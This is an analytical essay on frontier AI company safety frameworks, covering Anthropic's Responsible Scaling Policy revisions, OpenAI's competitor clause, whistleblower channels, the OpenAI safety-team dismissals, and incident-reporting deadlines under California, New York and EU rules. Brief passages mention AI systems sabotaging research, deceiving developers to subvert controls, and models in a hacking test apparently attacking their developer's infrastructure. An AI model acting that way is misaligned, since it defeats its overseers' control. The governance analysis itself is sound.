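Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for answering an alert and no default action if staff are unsure. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development decisions, but an engineer could not safely wait for one person who might be asleep. Anthropic's internal procedures may well give on-call staff more authority. If Anthropic describes such a procedure in a Risk Report, the policy requires it to follow that description or track and report noteworthy changes, so a Risk Report would be a useful place to publish one.

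Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert" to mean a sign that a model is nearing a Critical Capability Level. An engineer who searched the framework for help with an urgent alert would therefore first find a procedure designed to take days or weeks.

Google DeepMind and Meta may have internal rules at least as strict as OpenAI's. Companies have good reason to keep most of a runbook secret, but they could publish the deadline, the default and who may order a pause without revealing what sets off an alert.

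## Exceptions, competitor clauses and changing the rules

Pausing one evaluation costs a company little, but holding back a finished model or defending its weights against a foreign intelligence service can set the company back months and lose it a great deal of revenue. Staff facing such a decision need to know whether the framework still binds them.

A company can avoid a burdensome requirement in its framework by using a written exception, invoking a clause that depends on what competitors do, or changing the framework itself. Written exceptions have limits set in advance, but changes to the framework don't, so it matters who must approve a change and how much notice the company gives.

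### Written exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a well-designed exception for a model whose ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. It allowed quicker or simpler interim measures as long as they gave "the same level of assurance", and the executives who approved them had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If several options were safe enough, staff had to choose the one that changed least for customers.

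Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is looser. Anthropic may depart from the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. For lasting changes, but not temporary ones, it should make "a strong attempt" to avoid a significant increase in risk.

Suppose a filter keeps blocking a large customer's legitimate research, and a sales manager asks an engineer to switch it off for a week. The policy does not specify who may approve this or how long a "temporary" exception can last. The public might learn of it six months later. By contrast, a nuclear plant that needs 80 hours for a repair limited to 72 can ask the regulator not to enforce the limit once, and it needs the answer before the 72 hours run out.

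### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote the company's short version: if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". On its own, that sounds like permission to copy the least careful company in the industry. The Preparedness Framework is stricter. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must:

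- rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system;
- conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

Staff could gather some of this evidence. They can attack a rival's public model and count how often it helps. They cannot see how the rival monitors accounts or guards its weights, so they could show that its filters are weak without knowing whether its safeguards are weak overall. But if the facts remain in doubt, OpenAI must keep its own safeguards in place, because the clause lets it loosen them only after confirming those facts.

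Goldman and Kahn also report that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the line as a sign that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the "race to the bottom" was speeding up. The conditions partly address this criticism, since OpenAI would have to stay more protective than its rival, but the difference could be small. On a ten-point scale of protection, a company at nine could drop to four after a rival released a model at three, if it judged that overall risk would barely change. The clause also has no rule for restoring the safeguards once the rival improves.

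### Anthropic's marginal-risk argument

Anthropic's version 3.4 allows a related argument, which the company calls marginal risk analysis. In this analysis, the company argues that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose.

Suppose a rival already sells a poorly protected model that creates a 4% chance of catastrophe each year. Anthropic has a similar model with better safeguards, which would create a 1% chance if it were the only such model on the market. Most attackers who could misuse it would use the rival's anyway, so releasing Anthropic's model would raise the total from 4% to 4.2%. The absolute risk from Anthropic's model is 1%, but the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

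But every company can make this calculation. If five developers each treat the other four's practices as fixed, each can show that its own contribution is small, and none has much reason to improve. Yet the total might fall below 1% if all five improved together.

The argument is also weaker for misaligned models than for misuse. An attacker needs only one model, so a second adds little risk. But a company that loses control of its model can't argue that the accident would have happened anyway. If two companies each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one accident is almost 2% (1 − 0.99²).

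Anthropic has set some conditions on using the marginal risk argument. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The report must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

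It is a real check, but staff would have to decide when it applies. The policy requires extra explanation when a marginal risk argument matters "partly" and two more approvals when it plays "a major role", but it gives no test for telling the two apart. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and is also one of the two people who would lose the final say if the role were judged major. The board and the trust approve Risk Reports, so a manager who relied on marginal risk for a launch between reports would have nothing to submit until the next one. On a cautious reading, the launch would have to wait until then.

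### When Anthropic promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.4 describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's duties depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
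| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

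Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. If it knew that two rivals had excellent safeguards but knew nothing about a third, its promise wouldn't apply. Doubt therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue, which is the opposite of its effect under OpenAI's clause. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

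Evidence of a better safeguard would be the easiest for staff to find, because companies publish descriptions of their filters and monitoring. The competitor's costs are harder to discover. For the two scenarios that can lead to a delay, staff would need far more information, including what rivals' unreleased models can do and how fast their research is moving.

Anthropic's secrecy shows how hard this would be. METR's reviewers saw extensive internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An OpenAI employee could read METR's conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret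 much of it.

Anthropic and its competitors share a reasonable motive for redaction. An independent body could see every company's evidence and tell each one only whether the others had crossed the threshold and had adequate safeguards. Anthropic recommends that third parties take on much of this role for the whole industry. Until they do, Anthropic's staff probably can't show that either scenario applies.

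### The first real test, in November 2026

On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet its threshold for research accelerated by AI. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing, adds that the company admitted it had once noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened, and said it might rewrite the policy.

Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had not observed the acceleration in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because an expected doubling of progress also meets the threshold.

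The scenario in which Anthropic leads applies if the company has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. After 10 November, a safety manager could have argued that the first condition was met, though a colleague could have replied that the announcement was about the company's pace and did not identify any model. Anthropic could hardly have met the second condition, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Under the published text, Anthropic therefore did not have to wait.

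On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had written in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. But no rule clearly required this pause, so Anthropic has no rule for deciding when to end it.

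### The security edit of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 changed the security standard it had to meet. The only substantive change in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, was to a footnote about employees who might steal model weights. The table compares Anthropic's March wording with the new wording.

| | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
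|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic will control | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| People outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access |

"Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill, so it includes an engineer of ordinary ability who can request an afternoon's access to those systems. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Its main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that must be stopped, so a security engineer who missed the footnote would prepare for more than the standard requires.

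Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. For biological weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It judged that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it was mostly concerned that an AI system would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

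This is a fair argument about likelihood, but it understates the damage from a theft. A single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall the weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

The edit may have changed what Anthropic had to prove more than it changed what the company did. Anthropic kept controls that hinder insiders, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Its staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop employees with authorised access, and the new wording made the standard clearer by settling on the reading that was easier to meet. But Anthropic made the change a week before it had to meet the standard, so the change was bound to look as if the company had weakened the standard in order to pass.

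### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned some of version 2.2's requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Version 2.2 had required safeguards at each threshold, and Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not provide them.

The difference is clearest for automated research. Version 2.2 required a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to meet at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop states from stealing the weights. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends a similar level of security for the industry, but its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically and improve its search for jailbreaks. A security manager can do all of this without reaching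 the level of security that would stop a state from stealing the weights.

Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the Risk Reports, it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The Roadmap lists dated goals that are "not hard commitments", although the company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it.

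The Roadmap has had some success. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months ahead of the January 2027 target. It had also launched its security research projects by April. These goals are easier to follow than "meet ASL-4", a standard the company never fully defined. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

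The rewrite had a less noticed effect on cybersecurity. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explaining why. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold either, but it listed cyberattacks as a capability to investigate and suggested limiting access to models that were good at them. The policy no longer contained this guidance when staff had to decide that spring who should get Claude Mythos Preview.

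### Could Anthropic have kept the old promises?

Anthropic argues that it could not sensibly keep the old commitments on its own. If it stopped while others continued, it would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, and less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the strongest security against states is not currently possible.

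Taken literally, "could not" is too strong. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to pausing training if it lacked the required security, and a company can always keep a promise to stop. Anthropic's real claim is that pausing unilaterally would sacrifice too much and achieve too little.

The events of 2026 support part of that claim. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic held back new releases in November, so one company can withstand a limited pause. Neither step comes close to the years-long stop that security against states might require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

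The other argument for the rewrite is that the old policy distorted judgment. Everyone involved had a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold if the opposite finding could force the company to stop work. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think it had led to an unreasonable decision.

The text of version 2.2 supports his point. By default, it requires stronger safeguards in doubtful cases. This works well when the safeguards are nearly ready, as they were for ASL-3, but it puts great pressure on the people who write the assessment when nobody knows how to build the safeguards.

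Anthropic's announcement of 10 November is the best evidence that the new approach helps. The company declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its most serious research threshold, which would have been much harder if the declaration had required it to stop. But it did so in a filing for investors, where leaving out a serious risk can lead to lawsuits, so securities law may partly explain the declaration. And five days earlier, METR had suggested that models from July might already have met the threshold.

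### Honesty, and what others may copy

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3 but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise to pause, and fallen behind when it did so. It could have kept the promise but used its exception for competitors when it would otherwise have had to pause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think openness about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not keep.

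They are right as far as the staff who apply the policy are concerned, because an employee who plans around a pause that the leadership has privately ruled out will prepare the wrong things. But being open about one promise didn't require Anthropic to replace it with so few others. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Both would take few resources, and neither depends on competitors.

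They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before the rewrite. When Google DeepMind revised its framework two months after Anthropic, it raised its security standard for misuse and did not copy the weakening, though it is only one company.

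### Is a rule that changes when it binds still a rule?

Critics object that if a company rewrites a rule once the rule becomes inconvenient, it never had one. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was.

Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards always had an exception, which later versions broadened. The 2023 policy reportedly let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.2 required only that another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and that this posed a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3 made following the stricter standard conditional from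 the start. The earlier promise was in the opening sentence, but its exception was in footnote 17, so readers could miss that it was conditional unless they read the footnotes carefully.

The timing gives the critics more support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic was still struggling to rule out that its models had crossed its entry-level research threshold. Crossing it would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Anthropic had removed both the threshold and the requirement. But the change did not spare Anthropic an immediate pause, and the rewrite had been under way for about a year. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 also covered much of what the written case would have.

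The higher research threshold would have been a more serious constraint. Version 2.2 put normal progress at about 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from later improvements. The threshold was two years' progress in one, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Version 3.4 measures the doubling differently, so November's forecast might not have met the old definition. If it had, Anthropic would have needed security against states before going further. It would then have had to stop, invoke footnote 17 or rewrite the policy under far more public pressure than in February.

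The critics are therefore right that the old promise did not last until the situation it was meant for. A company can still have good reason to loosen a rule. Anthropic was right to drop its three-month testing deadline, for example, because the deadline made the tests worse. But staff need to know that the rule they are applying today will still apply when the test results come in.

Anthropic's procedure for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff little assurance that the rules will stay the same while they apply them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish on the same day. A threshold could change after an evaluation team begins a week of testing and before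 it reports the results.

Anthropic could let stricter rules take effect immediately but give 30 days' public notice of looser ones. Under that policy, the security edit published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June. Anthropic would have had to meet the old wording to release Opus 4 when it did, or delay the release by three weeks.

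## Raising concerns, outside checks and legal reporting

An employee who believes their company is breaking its own framework can complain internally and, in some cases, to a government agency. Outside reviewers and the law provide further checks. Most of these checks begin only after the company has acted.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Suppose an evaluator discovers that Anthropic has switched off a filter described in its latest Risk Report and that nobody has recorded the change. This may be a breach, because Anthropic promised to track and report noteworthy deviations. Anthropic's earlier policy promised staff a way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) anonymously, but the RSO might be the person who approved the change.

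In version 3.4, Anthropic lets staff choose whom to tell. Besides the RSO, the options must include an executive who isn't the RSO's subordinate. Staff can give their names or stay anonymous. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct the problem if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. This is a good rule because investigators cannot keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, and it may also tell the public.

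The weakness is timing, because the policy doesn't define "promptly" and complaints reach the board by the faster route only after Anthropic has substantiated them. If the evaluator reports the missing filter on 1 December and the next quarterly update is at the end of February, the directors could first hear of a disputed complaint three months later. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold the release in the meantime. Anthropic could fix this by forwarding any complaint about an imminent release to a director within a day, before anyone has decided whether it is correct.

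There is also no special route for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the RSO. An executive who doesn't report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive. The board member who hears complaints about the RSO doesn't have to be independent of management, since Anthropic's chief executive is also a director. The company's separate noncompliance reporting policy may be stricter on these points.

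Anthropic revised that separate policy in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because the framework leaves so many terms undefined. An engineer who wonders whether a month without a filter still counts as "temporary" can ask without accusing anyone. But the RSO interprets the policy, so the answer may come from the person whose decision prompted the question.

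Employees can report only the problems they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the others a minimally redacted version. The company explained that some information was too sensitive to share with a growing workforce. That is reasonable, but an engineer who gets the redacted version may be unable to tell whether a missing safeguard was a breach or a change explained in the full report.

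### Reporting at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's company-wide *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff to raise problems through ordinary discussion where possible, and sets out separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, noted that the policy includes violations of the Preparedness Framework among its examples of safety concerns. An evaluator can therefore report a skipped required test as a safety concern without having to argue that it is misconduct.

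OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously at any hour through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024. The company also acknowledges their right to go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

OpenAI's deadlines are the most useful part because staff who raise a concern know when to expect a response. According to AIWI, the company commits to acknowledging a concern within two business days, giving an update within 30 days, and checking for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. However, if an evaluator reported a skipped test on 1 December and the model launched on 4 December, it would have been in use for almost four weeks by the time the update was due.

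Subject-matter experts and senior leaders review safety concerns, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may become involved. AIWI found it unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company.

Google's general code of conduct lets staff report a suspected violation of any company policy to a manager, the personnel department or an ethics helpline, which accepts anonymous reports. The code prohibits retaliation, but it covers every kind of workplace problem and doesn't set a timetable for answering a complaint about a skipped evaluation.

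| Company | Whom staff can tell | Anonymous reports | What must happen next | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The RSO, another executive, or a board member if the complaint concerns the RSO | Yes | A prompt investigation, a written record and quarterly updates to the board | A promise to protect reporters from retaliation |
| OpenAI | Normal channels or the Integrity Line | Yes | Acknowledgement in two business days and an update within 30 days | A ban on retaliation, with a check after the case closes |
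| Google DeepMind | A manager, the personnel department or the ethics helpline | Yes | Review under Google's general procedures | A ban on retaliation in the code of conduct |

OpenAI's procedure is better for an employee who wants an answer, and Anthropic's is better for one who wants the directors to know. A company could easily combine the two.

Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people from speaking. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, in ways that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such clause must also let them disclose that it exists. OpenAI used non-disparagement clauses until May 2024, when it released former employees from them after critical press coverage.

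### Protection under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives some employees rights that don't depend on a company's promises. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

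These companies must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates. Every quarter, they must also share reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Google's safety evaluators in California therefore have a right to monthly updates, regardless of what the company's code of conduct omits. The quarterly rule also closes part of the gap concerning the chief executive in Anthropic's policy.

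The law protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

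An engineer outside the safety teams doesn't get these protections, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law.

Breaking a framework isn't always illegal. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published "frontier AI framework", and companies now designate separate documents for that purpose. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, while Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. An Anthropic employee who finds that the board has missed a quarterly update under the policy would have to check whether the law or the compliance document also requires it. Employees should be able to tell which document has legal force without asking a lawyer.

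The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A plausible accident that would kill 100 people therefore falls under the legal framework, but an evaluator using the better-known Preparedness Framework could conclude that it is below the threshold.

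### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the breach at OpenAI's request. Wang was a programme manager.

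OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the breach. The company said on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It still gave no details of what each person had done.

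The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. By their account, he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives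 and board members, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked for the access to be removed.

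All three denied leaking information about Astra to The Information, a technology news outlet. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information are clear, while the researchers say the norms for working with outsiders were unsettled. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general ban on sharing confidential material and still leave an employee unsure how it applies to an investigator the company itself invited in. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI had good grounds without the policies, the messages or a written statement of reasons.

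### What the dismissals mean for someone with a concern

The dismissals are not direct evidence that OpenAI's reporting channels fail. Neither side has said that the three were dismissed for using the Integrity Line or for filing a complaint about the Preparedness Framework. The three wrote to the oversight bodies after they had left. A ban on retaliation for reporting a concern also doesn't protect employees from discipline for breaking an unrelated rule.

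But the dismissals are a good reason for colleagues to hesitate before raising concerns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now lead to dismissal, staff would be "left guessing where the line is". An employee deciding whether to report a skipped test can't know whether the company will later search their old emails and find a violation. This uncertainty could deter people from reporting even if every dismissal was justified.

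Legal protection is also weaker for employees who talk to an evaluator such as METR. METR is not a government authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, so telling it about a danger is not one of the disclosures SB 53 protects. An OpenAI employee who took the same information to the attorney general would be much better protected. This is odd, because METR is far better equipped than the attorney general to judge whether an evaluation was sound.

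OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving each employee who works with an outside reviewer a short written mandate. It would name the reviewer, list the material the employee may share, and identify someone who can give same-day approval for anything else. Employees who stayed within the mandate would be safe, and the company could identify a specific breach if someone exceeded it. The researchers similarly urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

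If OpenAI had good grounds, it could also give each person the reasons in writing, without having to publish them. The person could then contest the reasons, and the Safety and Security Committee could compare them with what the company said later.

### Anthropic's procedural review

About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether a Risk Report came out within six months and whether the board received its quarterly updates. But the review does not cover whether the outcome was right, so Anthropic would pass even if the argument for releasing a model was poor, provided the chief executive and the RSO followed the procedure in approving it.

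This narrow scope makes the review feasible. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, and its rules on conflicts of interest apply only to the people who review Risk Reports. So the procedural reviewer could be a firm that depends on Anthropic for much of its income.

Anthropic itself published the most detailed account of its lapses, in October 2024. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques, it disclosed two smaller problems. It had replaced the placeholder tasks specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. In another domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A procedural reviewer could have found the first problem by comparing two lists of tasks, but finding the second required someone who understood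 what the tests could show.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

Reviewers of a Risk Report assess whether it contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Anthropic shows them everything except what it must withhold for legal reasons, although it can divide the sections among several reviewers. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

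The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They also need a reason to be candid, so Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. Few organisations meet all these conditions.

Anthropic aims to make such reviews normal, but must complete one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report covers models past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully deciding whether to agree with the company. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each judge redactions significant, so none of them can block a review by disagreeing with the others.

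This rule may soon apply, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold. But it based the announcement on a forecast, so a sceptical manager could argue that the next Risk Report, due by mid-February, covers no model past the threshold and therefore doesn't have to be reviewed. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

The review would still come late, after the chief executive and the RSO had approved the report. Anthropic must give the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days. If the directors received the report on 14 February, the reviewers would have it by 21 February and should publish their comments by 23 March. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

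METR's review of the August report shows that the process can produce real disagreement, here over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed the research threshold. Commenting on version 3.0, Williams and Freund had written that the new reports increase transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". A reviewer with access to private evidence reduces that reliance, even when the public can't see the evidence.

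### Outside checks at OpenAI

OpenAI makes weaker commitments. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it "may" seek advice from independent evaluators and other experts, including on whether its safeguards are sufficient. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and must write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU's code. The document doesn't require an outsider to take part in that assessment.

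OpenAI has gone further in practice, as the METR investigation shows. According to Korbak and colleagues, Sam Altman publicly committed on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could notice a skipped test while there was still time to run it. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR.

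### Legal deadlines

SB 53 and the European Union's rules turn some of the frameworks' vaguer promises into duties with deadlines. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Law and trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
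|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: a critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation |
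| SB 53: release of a new frontier model | The public | A transparency report no later than release | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: a material change to the company's framework | The public | 30 days, with reasons | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027: a critical safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
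| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code: a serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code: a death | The same | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code: other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days | The same |

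The EU deadlines apply to the first report, which can be incomplete. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This is sensible because staff can meet a two-day deadline even if they don't yet know the cause.

OpenAI's own document is less helpful to the person who has to file. OpenAI says it will report to the authorities "within the required deadlines" but does not list them. A table like this one on the first page of OpenAI's incident plan would save an engineer from looking up the deadlines during an emergency. OpenAI may well have such a table internally.

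### When the clock starts

The Hugging Face breach shows that even a numerical deadline can be hard to apply. OpenAI's responders found the compromised service on 5 July and the likely link to Hugging Face on 19–20 July. If the breach was a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline could have been 20 July, counting from the first discovery, or 4 August, counting from the second. The EU Code's five-day deadline, counting from 20 July, would have been 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after the earliest of these deadlines and before the other two.

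A lawyer could argue either way on whether SB 53 required a report at all. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach is not known to have hurt anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models were in a hacking test, but OpenAI had not asked them to attack its own infrastructure.

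Staff who are unsure whether a legal report is required should file one. An unnecessary report takes a few hours of work, whereas a late one can lead to a penalty and leaves the authorities less able to help. None of the three companies has published such a default.

### Penalties and enforcement

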